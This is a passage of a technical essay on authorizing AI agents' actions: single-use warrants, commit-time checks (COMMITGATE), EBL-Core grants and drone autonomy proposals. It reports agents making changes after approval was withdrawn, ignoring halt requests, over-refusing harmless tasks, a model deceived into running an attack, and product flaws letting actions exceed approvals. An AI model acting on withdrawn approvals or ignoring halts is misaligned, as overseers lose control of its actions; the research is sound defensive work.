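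To prevent replay of payments, deletions and other actions with lasting effects, the draft requires the service to record the random number in each proof and refuse any proof whose number is already recorded. This stops an eavesdropper from resending a captured proof, but it doesn't stop the agent from using the warrant again, because the agent signs a new proof with a new number for every attempt.

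A service could also record the warrant's identifier as used. But if the warrant allows further derivation, its holder can derive and use a child with the same limits and a new identifier. The issuer can prevent this by making the warrant the last permitted link in the chain. Even then, a coordinator could mistakenly derive two warrants for the same invoice. The payment service can catch all of these cases by keeping a list of paid invoice numbers, and Niyikiza recommends an extra safeguard against duplicates of this kind for high-value operations.

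### Why an offline check cannot enforce single use

Adding a use limit to Tenuo's format would not be enough to make a warrant single-use across services that have no contact with each other. Suppose two such payment services, A and B, can both accept a warrant. B bases its decision on the warrant, the agent's proof, the time and its own records. If A accepts the warrant at noon, none of these change as a result, so at 12:01 B must give the same answer as if A had never received it. The agent can therefore use the warrant twice unless B would also refuse a warrant that nobody has used, which would make the warrant worthless there.

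A signature stays valid after use, so better cryptography does not prevent reuse. Tenuo's proofs have an optional field that names the intended service, so one service can reject a proof addressed to another. But the agent fills in this field and can sign a separate proof for each service.

The simplest way to prevent reuse is to let only one sink accept the warrant and have it count each use. With Tenuo, an issuer could name a payment tool that only one bank's ledger runs. The ledger still does not need to contact the issuer, and it can delete its record of a warrant once the warrant expires. However, if the ledger is down, no payments go through, and if staff restore it from an old backup, it may accept a used warrant again.

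A company that needs several sinks can have them all check a shared record. Payments can then continue when one sink fails, but each payment must wait for a network response, and the record must let only one of two simultaneous duplicate requests through. A sink that cannot reach the record must refuse the payment or risk paying twice. Niyikiza requires shared tracking for full protection against replayed proofs but leaves the choice of database and its guarantees to the operator. Chokepoint, another vendor that calls its tokens warrants, marks its limits on spending and frequency as "stateful". Its spending limit applies to the total across all calls under a warrant, including those by agents further down the chain.

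The third option is to divide a quota in advance. If a company allows ten payments a day, it can assign five to each of two sinks, which then count separately and never exceed ten between them. This can waste capacity, because one sink may refuse a sixth payment while the other has four left, and moving the surplus requires a connection. A single use cannot be divided, so it has to be assigned to one sink.

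### A drone that loses its link

Offline checking is most useful for machines without a reliable connection. Suppose a commander authorizes a drone to strike one vehicle, once, within the next twenty minutes, and jamming then cuts the link. The sink is the drone's own weapon release, so it can check the signature and time limit and keep the counter on board. The warrant remains single-use without contact, provided the counter survives a restart and the targeting software cannot reset it.

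However, the commander can no longer cancel the strike, even if the vehicle has stopped outside a clinic or its crew has surrendered. Tenuo's library can apply any lists of revoked warrants it receives, but none will reach this drone. A short warrant lifetime limits the problem, but a long flight without contact needs a longer one. Niyikiza accepts that disconnected systems may need longer lifetimes and warns that these give an attacker more time to use a stolen key. Longer lifetimes also lengthen the check-to-use gap.

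Counting becomes difficult again with two drones, because both may fire if both carry a warrant for the same vehicle. The commander can give the warrant to only one drone, but if that drone loses contact, nobody at headquarters knows whether the enemy has destroyed it or only jammed it. Sending a replacement at once risks two strikes. If the commander waits until the warrant expires, plus a margin for error in the drone's clock, the missing drone can no longer strike, but the commander still may not know whether it has already fired.

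### Proposals for military systems

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposes rules for such systems in two articles for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point. The views are his own. His first article describes what he calls the authority gap. US policy requires commanders to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but a machine can finish acting before anyone can intervene.

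Oktenli wants a mechanism outside the AI model to decide whether an action is allowed, because an enemy who controls the model's inputs can persuade it to abandon its own restraint. He cites an intrusion disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers convinced a model that its attack on about thirty organizations was an authorized exercise. The check is harder to defeat if it relies on a hardware component that the AI system does not control. The same component could hold a protected counter for used warrants.

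The system's freedom to act would depend on the stakes. A drone might collect sensor data or change position on its own, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval. Before any high-stakes action, the system would pause for a fixed period and abort if no authorization arrived in that time. Some current systems do the reverse and proceed unless someone objects. Oktenli argues that whatever such a system completes before a person can react has in effect happened without authority.

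He also points out that harm can come from a series of steps that each look harmless, which a check on single actions will miss. A warrant for each step would have this weakness unless the issuer also considered the steps before it. A warrant for the strike itself would at least require a decision before the step that cannot be undone.

In the second article, also for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli considers how a weapon should regain a permission it has lost. In the example, a loitering munition, which circles an area while it looks for a target, loses its data link and satellite navigation. It correctly gives up its permission to attack, but then one clean position update arrives, or the link returns for a moment. If the software restores full permission as soon as a reading crosses a threshold, an enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by switching jamming on and off.

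Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Permission ends as soon as a condition fails, and it returns only after sustained good evidence, confirmation from an independent source or new input from an operator. The restored permission stays tied to the evidence that justified it, so it lapses if the target track, navigation data or model version changes before the weapon fires. This would narrow the check-to-use gap in a way that an expiry time cannot. Oktenli does not set a general waiting period, because a defensive system under mass attack needs a different rule from a munition near civilians. He reports no tests of either proposal.

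### The case for autonomy without a connection

If inaction is the default, an enemy can protect an area by jamming it. Oktenli responds that a weapon without a link should lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed. It could still navigate, follow a target or return to base, and might attack certain targets if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

Michael Carey, head of the American Society for AI, goes further in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), also a personal view and published by another West Point institute, the Lieber Institute. He argues that human approval of each attack cannot be the main safeguard, because it requires a working link, time to decide and an attentive operator. In Ukraine, jamming routinely cuts the link in a belt that the commander of Ukraine's drone forces puts at about 25 kilometres on each side of the front. Human involvement often ends when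 the drone locks on to a target hundreds of metres away. Where the link holds, operators face more decisions than they can properly review, and Carey thinks that approving a machine's target in seconds only makes the machine's judgment look like a human one. He accepts that individual approval still works in quieter areas and with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam.

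Carey proposes that commanders make their decisions before launch. They would divide a map into cells, rate the risk in each and set how much autonomy a drone may have there and for how long. In a cell with no civilians or friendly forces, a suitably certified drone could attack specified kinds of target by itself. The limit would be much stricter around a hospital. The drone would carry the map and find its position with instruments that work under jamming. When a period ended or the drone crossed a boundary, it would switch to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded a new designation. The map would record who classified each cell and when, so investigators could ask whether that person had classified it correctly.

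Like a Tenuo warrant, these cells limit the action, work without contact and expire, but do not limit the number of uses, so a drone could attack repeatedly until they expired. They also rely on facts that may change after launch, for instance if civilians enter a cell that was empty. Carey recognizes that keeping the designations accurate as the battle moves is the hard part.

Carey and Oktenli disagree most about what a drone should do near a hospital when the link is down. Oktenli would have it abort unless a person had approved the strike, while Carey would let it decide alone if its certification were high enough. The better choice depends partly on how trustworthy that certification is, and Carey concedes that it will never be perfect.

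Carey's argument about jamming shows that some authority has to be on board before the link fails, but not that this authority must be reusable. A commander could load a drone with three warrants for three identified targets, each with its own deadline, and the onboard counter could use them up one at a time. That would not work for targets nobody has identified before launch, which are the ones for which Carey most wants autonomy. A counter could still cap the number of attacks in a cell, but the machine would then choose the targets.

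## COMMITGATE and approvals withdrawn before the agent acts

A jammed drone may carry out a strike that its commander would have cancelled. Agents with a working connection can make a similar mistake if the software that executes their actions doesn't check whether the approval is still valid. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a preprint by PORTICO's author, studies such cases and proposes a monitor called COMMITGATE. The preprint appeared in July, when the monitor was called CommitGuard, and was revised considerably in November.

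In the paper's deployment example, an agent has approval to release a particular build of a program, but the person responsible withdraws the approval before the agent acts. The build hasn't changed, so it still passes a check against the approved file, and the agent releases it. The result looks correct afterwards because the expected program is running in the expected place, even though the release was no longer authorized when it happened.

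### The check-to-use gap

In the best-known example of a check-to-use gap, a program with special rights checks that a user may write to a file, and the user swaps the file for a link to a protected one before the program opens it. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026), a September preprint from the Institute of Energetic Paradigm, traces the problem through several fields. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation already required a check at each access. Bishop and Dilger studied races between check and use in 1996, and Park and Sandhu's 2004 usage-control model covers rights that can change during use. Database researchers treat the moment when a change becomes final as a separate event.

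The gap between checking and acting is often longer with agents, and what they check may not be what they act on. An agent may look at a payment page, note which button belongs to which account, and click several steps later. If the page has redrawn in the meantime, the button may belong to a different account. Santos-Grueiro staged this in Chrome, where the unprotected run changed the wrong account while the page displayed "Change saved". Similarly, an approval can become a queued write, or one agent's result can become another agent's input, and by then there may be no link between the pending action and the approval behind it.

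An agent can still act on a withdrawn approval even if the approval has a short expiry or is bound to an exact action. Shu generated 10,302 situations in which the agent's circumstances might change between approval and action, and 4,403 of the requests became invalid. Checking only at the time of approval let all the invalid requests through, checking only that the action matched the approved one let through 60.5%, and checking only the state of the authorization let through 39%. Combining the checks stopped every invalid request and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. Shu designed both the changes and the verifier, although the program that generated the changes had no access to the verifier's results.

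### Five conditions at the moment of the write

Santos-Grueiro wants a property he calls commit-time authorization. Committing an action means making its effect durable, for instance by writing to a database. At that moment, the request needs a justification that meets up to five conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | Example of failure in a deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | The approval is still in force | The release owner has withdrawn it |
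| Current premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The production version has changed |
| Completed dependencies | All steps that had to come first have finished | A required test is still running |
| Exact binding | The approval covers this operation, target and content | The agent releases a different build |
| Eligible path | The run that produced the request is still valid | The coordinator has cancelled the run |

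In simplified notation, the definition is

CTA(x, C) ⇔ ∃J ∈ C : G(J, x) ∧ P(J, x) ∧ D(J, x) ∧ B(J, x) ∧ E(J, x).

Here x is the exact effect together with the state of the world at the moment of the write, and C is the set of justifications that accompany the request. G, P, D, B and E stand for the five conditions in the table. The formula requires at least one justification J that meets all five conditions by itself.

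Each kind of action has a policy that determines which conditions need evidence. A live grant and exact binding are always required. The paper's policy for publishing code to a Git repository, for example, also requires the repository to be at the expected version.

Under commit-time authorization, the same approval could justify another write while the conditions still hold, so an application that needs single use must declare the approval consumable. An agent can also hold an unused warrant whose underlying approval no longer exists. A system therefore needs both single use and commit-time authorization to stop duplicate payments and cancelled ones.

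### Approval 3 and approval 4

Requiring one justification to meet every condition prevents a mistake that is easy to make in code. Suppose an approver gives approval 3 for a change to a ticket at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, making it version 8, and the approver gives approval 4 for the change to the new version. The approver later withdraws approval 4 but not approval 3, perhaps because approval 3 seems obsolete.

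| | Is the approval in force? | Does its version match the ticket? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, for version 7 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4, for version 8 | No | Yes |

The agent now asks to make the change. A program that checks the conditions separately finds that approval number 3 is in force and that the version recorded with number 4 matches the current ticket. Both facts are currently true, so the program allows the write, even though nobody is currently approving a change to version 8.

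This is evidence pooling. In symbols, the faulty program checks

(∃J : G(J, x)) ∧ (∃K : P(K, x)),

where J and K may be different justifications. Better signatures would not help, because both approvals were genuine when the approver issued them.

COMMITGATE prevents pooling by requiring all the claims in a justification to carry the same identifier. When Santos-Grueiro removed that requirement in a test, the monitor allowed the pooled write, then blocked it once he restored the requirement. He found pooling only in cases he had constructed, so how often it occurs in real systems is unknown.

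The rule still allows several approvers. If the first withdraws and a second has given a complete approval for the same change, the agent can proceed on the second approval alone. A sink that receives only the first justification would refuse the write, so COMMITGATE passes it all the candidate justifications and the sink can select another.

### When the approval and the resource have different owners

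A trusted adapter gathers signed claims from the systems responsible for the relevant facts, while the agent carries only identifiers for them. COMMITGATE checks that the claims are complete, authentic, current and bound to the requested action. This check is provisional because the approval could be withdrawn before the write. The sink must therefore repeat the check in the same indivisible step as the write, for instance while holding a database lock.

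A lock on one database cannot stop an approval service elsewhere from changing its records. For this situation, the paper uses a reservation, which works as follows:

1. The approval service checks the justification COMMITGATE has selected against its own current records.
2. If the approval is still valid, the service issues a reservation for the exact effect. The reservation also fixes the resource's version and carries an expiry time and a fresh serial number.
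3. The sink locks the resource and checks the reservation, the version and the time.
4. In the same transaction, the sink carries out the write and records the serial number as used.

The reservation is in effect a single-use warrant issued by the approval service. Its benefit is clearest in an experiment with separate approval and ticket services. Five models each produced the same request three times in every condition, and the experimenter then changed the approval but left the ticket at version 7.

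| Event | No check | Version check during the write | Both services reread before the write | COMMITGATE with reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Applied | Applied | Applied | Applied |
| Approval ends before the recheck | Wrongly applied | Wrongly applied | Refused | Refused |
| Approval ends after the recheck | Wrongly applied | Wrongly applied | Wrongly applied | Refused |
| A fresh alternative approval exists | Applied | Applied | Applied | Applied |

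The version check fails here, as in the deployment example, because the resource has not changed. Rereading the approval catches a withdrawal made before the reread but misses one made between the reread and the write. Within each combination, all 15 executions gave the same result. This consistency is weak evidence about the models, because the request was fixed before the change and the defence then determined the outcome.

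In every live test of this kind, the owner withdrew approval before the approval service issued the reservation. If the owner withdraws it afterwards, the sink can still accept the reservation until it expires. In Santos-Grueiro's example, a reservation is issued at tick 10 of a logical clock and is valid through tick 12. A withdrawal at tick 11 does not stop a write at tick 12, but the sink refuses a write at tick 13. Prerequisite steps and path eligibility are also not checked again after the reservation is issued.

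If a reservation lasts τ and each service's clock is within ε of a common time, the delay between issue and write is at most τ + 2ε. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, the maximum is 1.002 seconds. Closing the remaining gap would require a reservation the approval service can revoke, or a commit that both services coordinate.

Very short reservations can expire before workers use them. When sixteen workers shared one client program, the median delay between issue and use was 342 milliseconds, so almost none could use a 100-millisecond reservation in time. Giving each worker its own process reduced the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and over 95% of requests for separate resources then succeeded. When all sixteen tried to change the same resource, only one succeeded, even with a ten-second reservation, because the first write changed the resource's version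 and the other fifteen reservations were tied to the earlier one.

### Seventeen flaws in shipped products

To find out whether such faults occur outside constructed tests, Santos-Grueiro reviewed security advisories for the agent products Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. He set his inclusion criteria before reading the advisories and found seventeen cases in which the vendor had fixed a flaw that let an action exceed an approval, an allowlist entry or an operator's policy.

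In twelve cases, the approval did not cover what the product did, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) describes one such flaw in OpenClaw, which can run commands on a user's computer. OpenClaw removed spaces around parts of a command before recording the approval, but ran the original text. A carefully placed space could therefore make it run a different program from the one the approver saw. Exact-action binding addresses this kind of mismatch if the approval screen and the execution code use the same representation of the action.

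The other five involved stale approvals. In one, after a user approved a harmless entry connecting Cursor to an outside tool, an attacker could replace the entry's command without triggering another approval request. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) lists Cursor 1.3 as the fix. Another flaw let someone get approval for OpenClaw to run a script and then rewrite the script before it ran.

Because of the script flaw, a warrant's digest has to cover the script's contents as well as the command's text. The approved command, `sh ./script.sh`, stayed the same when the script was rewritten, so a warrant with a digest of only that text would have passed the check. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), OpenClaw's first fix on 7 March covered shell scripts and a few other kinds. The next day, reviewers found that it had missed scripts for the programs Bun and Deno, and a complete fix followed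 on 9 March.

The advisories show that these faults reach users, but not how common they are. Thirteen of the seventeen concern OpenClaw. The classification is the author's own, but vendors labeled four of the five stale approvals as TOCTOU faults and none of the twelve scope mismatches, which supports the distinction.

### Whether models respect a withdrawn approval

Some of this machinery might be unnecessary if agents stopped when they learned that an approval had been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 artificial office and development tasks. The agents were told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions held. During each task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed another required fact. Some agents received no signal, some received a factual notice, and others had a tool for checking the status. The table shows the runs without protection at the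 sink in which the agent completed the task by making an unauthorized change.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's interface refused many of its tasks as possible cybersecurity work.

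The first column counts disobedience together with cases where the agent's ordinary tools could not reveal that the owner had silently withdrawn an approval. Those tools could reveal 14 of the other changes, yet Gemma still finished without authorization in 13 of those 14 cases, Sonnet in nine and GPT in eight.

Notices helped considerably. GPT, Fable and Sonnet almost always respected them. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, it sent the write together with the preparatory step, before the notice could arrive. The status tool mainly helped GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Sonnet also had the tool but used it after the change in only 12.

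In a separate study, the models saw an explicit warning that a required fact was no longer valid, and could either commit or abort. Qwen committed in 207 of 215 flagged cases, GPT in four, and Gemma and Sonnet in none. The low numbers partly reflect excessive caution, since GPT also aborted in all 54 harmless control cases and Sonnet committed in only 22.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured a related behaviour by telling agents to halt during a server health check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 trials. They acknowledged the request every time it arrived as a message in the conversation, but did not mention it when it appeared in a command's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials on the same task.

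In another test with six models, agents chose to stop in 28 of 120 trials, or 23%. When the surrounding software ended the agent's loop as soon as the halt signal appeared, all 120 runs stopped, which Munirathinam acknowledges follows from the design. Most of these models are older than those Santos-Grueiro tested, and a request to abandon a harmless check differs from a notice that an approval has ended. Still, both studies found large differences between models, so a company could not rely on an agent to cooperate without testing it.

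### Writes that the model cannot reconsider

Sometimes the agent has no opportunity to cooperate because the model gets no turn between the approval and the action. LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause before a write and wait for a person's approval. When the approval arrives, version 1.4.4, which Santos-Grueiro tested, carries out the write without checking whether circumstances have changed since the request.

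He ran five cases with each of five models, changing the approval or the ticket during the wait. LangChain carried out all 28 writes that reached this point, though none was authorized. In the matched runs with COMMITGATE's adapter, the adapter refused all 28, and no unauthorized writes occurred. The hosted models then reread the ticket and made 19 authorized writes.

In another LangChain case, the problem arose without outside interference. The models put two changes to a ticket in one message, and both were approved at version 7. The first change created version 8, which invalidated the approval for the second. LangChain made both changes, while the protected path blocked the second.

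A longer test used OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. Agents had to fix two historical bugs in Requests, a Python library, then run the tests and publish the code. A separate release service held one approval for production and another for staging. In some runs, the owner silently withdrew the production approval after the agent had read it.

GPT, Fable and Sonnet each had four runs in each condition. The method that checked only the repository's version allowed all 12 writes to production after the approval was withdrawn. The protected method checked the approval in the same Git transaction as the write. It allowed no writes after a withdrawal, but allowed all 12 when nothing had changed. In 11 of the 12 protected runs with a silent withdrawal, the agent then published to staging, as the release instructions directed. In the other run, it stopped. Qwen and Gemma often hit their request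 limits even without a withdrawal, so their runs provide little evidence.

The unauthorized versions passed the same software tests as the authorized ones. τ-bench, an established test of customer-service agents, also misses unauthorized actions. In 13 runs on its retail tasks, agents completed the work after the experimenter had revoked their authority. The official scoring program gave them full credit because it checks only the final database. A company that judges agents by completed tasks would miss these failures too.

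*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) found the same benefit from rechecking in a smaller, independent test. It covers agents recovering from failed steps, when an earlier approval may no longer fit the new plan. A system that relied on the original check refused none of 112 scripted operations with outdated authority, while one that rechecked before each sensitive operation refused all 112. The rechecking system also completed all 16 recoveries whose authority was still valid. The tests were run locally with planned actions, so they do not measure how often the problem arises in practice.

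### What COMMITGATE adds to a well-built sink

A system can enforce commit-time authorization without COMMITGATE. Santos-Grueiro compared four setups on browser, ticket and code-branch services, testing each with 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized actions. Without a guard, all 12 unauthorized actions went through, and a simple recheck of the resource still allowed nine. A native sink that enforced the full set of conditions allowed none, with or without COMMITGATE in front of it, and completed every authorized action in both cases.

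The protection therefore comes from checking the right facts together with the write. A bank could build those checks into its ledger and get the same safety. COMMITGATE makes it easier to use the same evaluator with different policies, refuse requests early and identify missing evidence. It is necessary for safety if the sink leaves some checks to it. The Git sink, for example, relies on COMMITGATE to authenticate claims and match them to the action.

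COMMITGATE's first check took only 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than direct authorization, averaged from median times in each setting. Direct authorization used the same reservations, so this difference excludes the time that reservations would add to a system without them. The complete process took about 47 to 57 milliseconds under light load. The tests did not cover services in different regions or a failure of the approval service.

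### The proofs and the facts they take for granted

Santos-Grueiro also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify a model of the system. The main result is that every write the sink recorded had a valid justification at the moment of the write. This holds even if approvals disappear or resources change between the system's steps.

The proof assumes that every protected write goes through the sink, that the check and the write happen as one step, and that the policy captures everything that matters. For reservations, the clocks must also stay within their stated error. The result that rules out evidence pooling also requires honest issuers and unique identifiers.

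COMMITGATE depends on honest issuers because it can verify who signed a claim but not whether the claim is true. In the example with approvals 3 and 4, if an issuer falsely pairs approval 3 with version 8 under one identifier, COMMITGATE receives a complete justification with current facts and accepts the write, although nobody approved that version.

The Lean proofs also do not show that the Python services match the model or recover correctly from a crash. In the model, the list of used serial numbers only grows, but restoring a real database from an old backup can remove serial numbers from the list.

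### Facts missing from the policy

An honest issuer cannot compensate for a policy that leaves out an important fact. If the policy for paying suppliers doesn't check whether the goods arrived, the sink will pay for goods that never came whenever the other conditions hold. Programmers can make this mistake even when they know what kind of fact they need to protect, as with the OpenClaw fix that overlooked Bun and Deno scripts.

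Shu tested this limit more broadly by running a reimplementation of CommitGuard against a suite of 2,560 attacks from CONTINUITY, a competing system. The suite includes requirements about where data came from and how other programs transformed it. The reimplementation let through 44.5% of the invalid effects, and Shu's own mechanism let through 25%. CONTINUITY let through none, but its own developers wrote the suite. Santos-Grueiro responds that the reimplementation used a different policy and sink from his own. This makes the result weaker evidence about COMMITGATE, but the failures still show that an accurate check of declared facts can miss an attack that depends on a fact that was not declared.

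Adding more facts to the policy can make it refuse harmless actions. In one test, a policy that counted changes across an entire service refused all nine harmless actions because something unrelated had changed, while a policy limited to facts about each action allowed all nine. Whoever writes the policy has to decide which changes would have affected the approval. For an invoice, a new bank account clearly would, but a corrected telephone number probably would not.

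### Information that has already left

A check at the final write also comes too late to stop the agent from disclosing information in earlier tool calls. Some agents save time by making searches or other tool calls before they know whether they will need the results. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent looks up tenancy law, but also searches for vacant apartments and loan rates in case they are needed. It discards those extra results, but the search providers have already received clues that the user may be facing eviction or short of money.

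The paper's first proposition is that if an outside observer keeps its own records, no policy that runs after the agent has chosen a plan can remove a call already in those records. The runtime can delete its copy of the search or reverse a database change, but it cannot erase the provider's record of the request. Restricting an agent to read-only actions does not solve this, because a search query can itself disclose information.

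Mohammadi and colleagues tested this by asking a model to infer a hidden sensitive fact from the calls a provider would see. On 30 prepared tasks, the model succeeded 44% of the time when the agent made only the calls it needed, and 97% when the agent also made calls in advance. Deleting sensitive details from the record afterwards left the rate at 97%. Replacing them with general terms before sending the calls reduced it to 53%, and using an internal substitute for the outside provider reduced it to 42%.

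The accounts agent could make a similar disclosure before it pays the 4,200-euro invoice. Suppose it asks an outside credit agency whether the supplier is likely to go bankrupt, and the company then withdraws approval for the payment. COMMITGATE can stop the transfer, but the agency already knows that the company has doubts about its supplier. To control that disclosure, the company would have to require a warrant for the credit inquiry as well.

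## EBL-Core and the grant that can be redeemed once

Under COMMITGATE, each application determines whether an approval can be used once or several times. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes single use compulsory in EBL-Core, the basic form of its specification. EBL-Core covers an action from the recorded instruction to the point where its permission is used. It is a conformance profile, a list of requirements that a product must meet before its maker can claim compliance. Companies can meet them with policy engines and databases they already own. The September preprint comes from Havenlon, whose researchers also wrote the framework that separates permitting an action from the action occurring. It includes a small test program but no working payment system.

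### From instruction to decision

EBL-Core starts from an intent object, a structured record of what someone with the necessary authority has asked for. For the 4,200-euro invoice, the finance manager might record that the accounts agent may pay this invoice to this supplier, up to 4,500 euros, by Friday. The agent then works out the details and submits a candidate action that specifies every one, including the account number and the exact amount. It cannot leave the account number to look up later.

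Two policies apply to the candidate. The root policy sets limits that local rules cannot override, and the operational policy holds the rules that change from month to month. Each also creates evidence obligations, which are facts that someone must document before the system can approve the payment. Here the root policy might require proof that the supplier is on the approved list and that the account holds enough money, and the operational policy might also require a manager's approval. The specification's worked example has the same structure, with a transfer of 7,500 USDC, a digital currency tied to the US dollar.

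The program that decides is the adjudicator. It computes the function

Γ_K(P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) → (d, r, π).

| Symbol | Meaning | For the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Γ | The adjudication function | The rules for combining everything below |
| K | Root policy, in a fixed version | At most 10,000 euros, approved suppliers only |
| P | Operational policy, in a fixed version | At most 5,000 euros |
| I | Intent object | Pay this supplier's invoice, up to 4,500 euros, by Friday |
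| x | Candidate action | 4,200 euros to one account number, for this invoice |
| Ev | Evidence | Supplier list, account statement, manager's approval |
| Ctx | Context, meaning other facts that affect the decision | The account is open and holds 20,000 euros |
| t | Time of the decision | Wednesday, 10:00 |
| d | Decision | ALLOW or DENY |
| r | Reason code | OK, or the first condition that failed |
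| π | Decision derivation | The steps that lead from the inputs to the decision |

In shortened notation, the adjudicator allows the payment only if

WellFormed ∧ Bound(I, x, Ctx, t) ∧ Permit_K ∧ Permit_P ∧ every q ∈ Q_K ∪ Q_P is VALID.

The inputs must be complete and correctly structured, the payment must stay within the intent, and both policies must permit the payment. Q_K and Q_P are the sets of obligations from the root and operational policies, and the evidence must satisfy every obligation q in either set. Any obligation with the status UNKNOWN, MISSING, EXPIRED or CONFLICT leads to a refusal. A CONFLICT occurs, for example, if two supplier lists disagree.

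The operational policy can add obligations but cannot remove or reinterpret those of the root policy. A department head could therefore lower the limit to 1,000 euros but could not waive the check on the supplier. Whoever has the right to replace the root policy could still waive that check.

The adjudicator may use only the listed inputs. It may not consult a clock or query a server or language model while it decides, so someone has to read the account balance beforehand and supply it as context. Given the same inputs, any two conforming adjudicators must reach the same decision for the same reason. If several conditions fail, a fixed order determines which one the adjudicator reports. An auditor can repeat the decision a year later from the stored inputs.

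### Why the decision record cannot pay the invoice

After an ALLOW decision, the agent still cannot pay. The system creates an Execution Release Contract (ERC), which records the decision and its basis. The ERC contains digests of the intent, payment, evidence, context and derivation, as well as the policy versions, obligations and validity period. A grant issuer checks the ERC and then creates an Execution Grant, a single-use warrant for this payment. The ERC is like the approved payment form in a company's files, and the grant is like the cheque.

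Wu and colleagues separate the ERC from the grant because a record of a decision has uses that don't require the power to pay. An outside auditor can check the reasoning in a copy of the ERC without gaining access to the money. The system can also create an ERC for a refusal, so that staff can see which condition failed, but the issuer must never create a grant from it. If the operational policy changes on Thursday, the grant becomes useless, but the ERC remains an accurate record of what the company decided on Wednesday. An ERC does not prove that anyone issued a grant or that the supplier received money.

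A company may store both objects in one signed file and run every stage on one server, provided its software keeps their roles distinct. The protection this separation gives then depends on who controls the stages. Wu and colleagues argue in their framework for high-risk systems that a second component adds no independent control if one party can change its rules, produce all the inputs it accepts or switch it off. Even though EBL-Core divides the work among eight roles, an administrator who can write intents, edit both policies, supply evidence and issue grants could approve almost any payment alone.

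The conditions for issuing a grant also do not require a check for earlier grants from the same ERC. An issuer that retries after a network fault could create two grants for one invoice, each valid for one payment. A company can prevent this by allowing only one grant per ERC or, as with Tenuo warrants, by keeping a list of paid invoices.

### A changed amount needs a new decision

Suppose the agent has its grant for 4,200 euros and then notices a delivery charge of 100 euros on the invoice. A payment of 4,300 euros would satisfy the intent and both policies, but the sink must refuse it because its digest differs from the one in the ERC. The agent has to submit the larger payment as a new candidate.

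A new decision is needed because the earlier one was based on facts about a different payment. The manager approved 4,200 euros, and nobody has compared the larger sum with the purchase order. In the specification's worked example, each piece of evidence identifies the exact transfer it supports, so old evidence cannot be attached to a new amount or recipient. One test changes the recipient from Alice to Bob, and the existing grant fails. A payment of 4,100 euros would fail too, since EBL-Core makes no exception for changes that look harmless.

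The digest protects only the fields it includes, as with OpenClaw's rewritten scripts, and some of those fields may still allow variation. The worked example fixes a maximum fee of 25 units, so the actual fee could presumably be anything below that.

At redemption, the sink also checks that both policy versions, the evidence and the context have not changed since the decision. In the worked example, the context includes the exact account balance and the ledger's version number. If a company approved ten invoices against the same ledger state, the first payment would change the balance and invalidate the other nine grants. Recording only whether the balance covers the payment might avoid many of these refusals. COMMITGATE had a similar problem when its policy counted unrelated changes across a whole service.

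*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026), another system for agents, requires the user to approve a signed list of actions before the agent can carry them out. Its strictest version, which required an exact match with the list, reduced the agents' usefulness on harmless tasks by 35 to 44 percentage points. Exact matching similarly hinders an agent that discovers the delivery charge halfway through its work.

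### Two requests for one grant

A new grant starts in the ISSUED state and can change state only once. It becomes CONSUMED when the sink redeems it, EXPIRED when its time runs out, or REVOKED when someone cancels it. If the grant expires on Friday with the invoice unpaid, nobody can reset it, and the agent needs a new one.

The rule for a successful redemption is

⟨g: ISSUED, s⟩ → ⟨g: CONSUMED, Δ(s, x)⟩.

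Here g is the grant, s is the state of the accounts before the payment, and Δ(s, x) is their state after action x. The arrow stands for one indivisible step, so no other request can act between the check, the payment and the change to CONSUMED.

Without this rule, a payment service might check the grant in one operation and mark it as used in another. It could then pay twice if the agent sent the same request twice and two processes handled the copies at the same time.

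| Step | Process A | Process B | Recorded state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads ISSUED | | ISSUED |
| 2 | | Reads ISSUED | ISSUED |
| 3 | Pays 4,200 euros | | ISSUED |
| 4 | | Pays 4,200 euros | ISSUED |
| 5 | Writes CONSUMED | | CONSUMED |
| 6 | | Writes CONSUMED | CONSUMED |

Both checks were correct when the processes made them. Afterwards, the store contains one properly spent grant, and the supplier has received 8,400 euros.

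Programmers make this mistake in widely available software. *CVE-2026-27128 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reports that Craft CMS, a system for managing websites, read a token's usage count, checked it against the limit and updated it in separate steps. An attacker who sent simultaneous requests could use a single-use token several times to impersonate another user. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53518* describes the same fault in Better Auth, a login component that looked up a single-use code and then deleted it in a separate step. Two requests could both find the code before either deleted it, and each then received its own set of access tokens.

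EBL-Core does not prescribe a particular remedy, but a database transaction with a lock is a common one:

```
redeem(grant, payment):
    begin transaction
        lock the grant and the account
        if grant.state is not ISSUED: refuse
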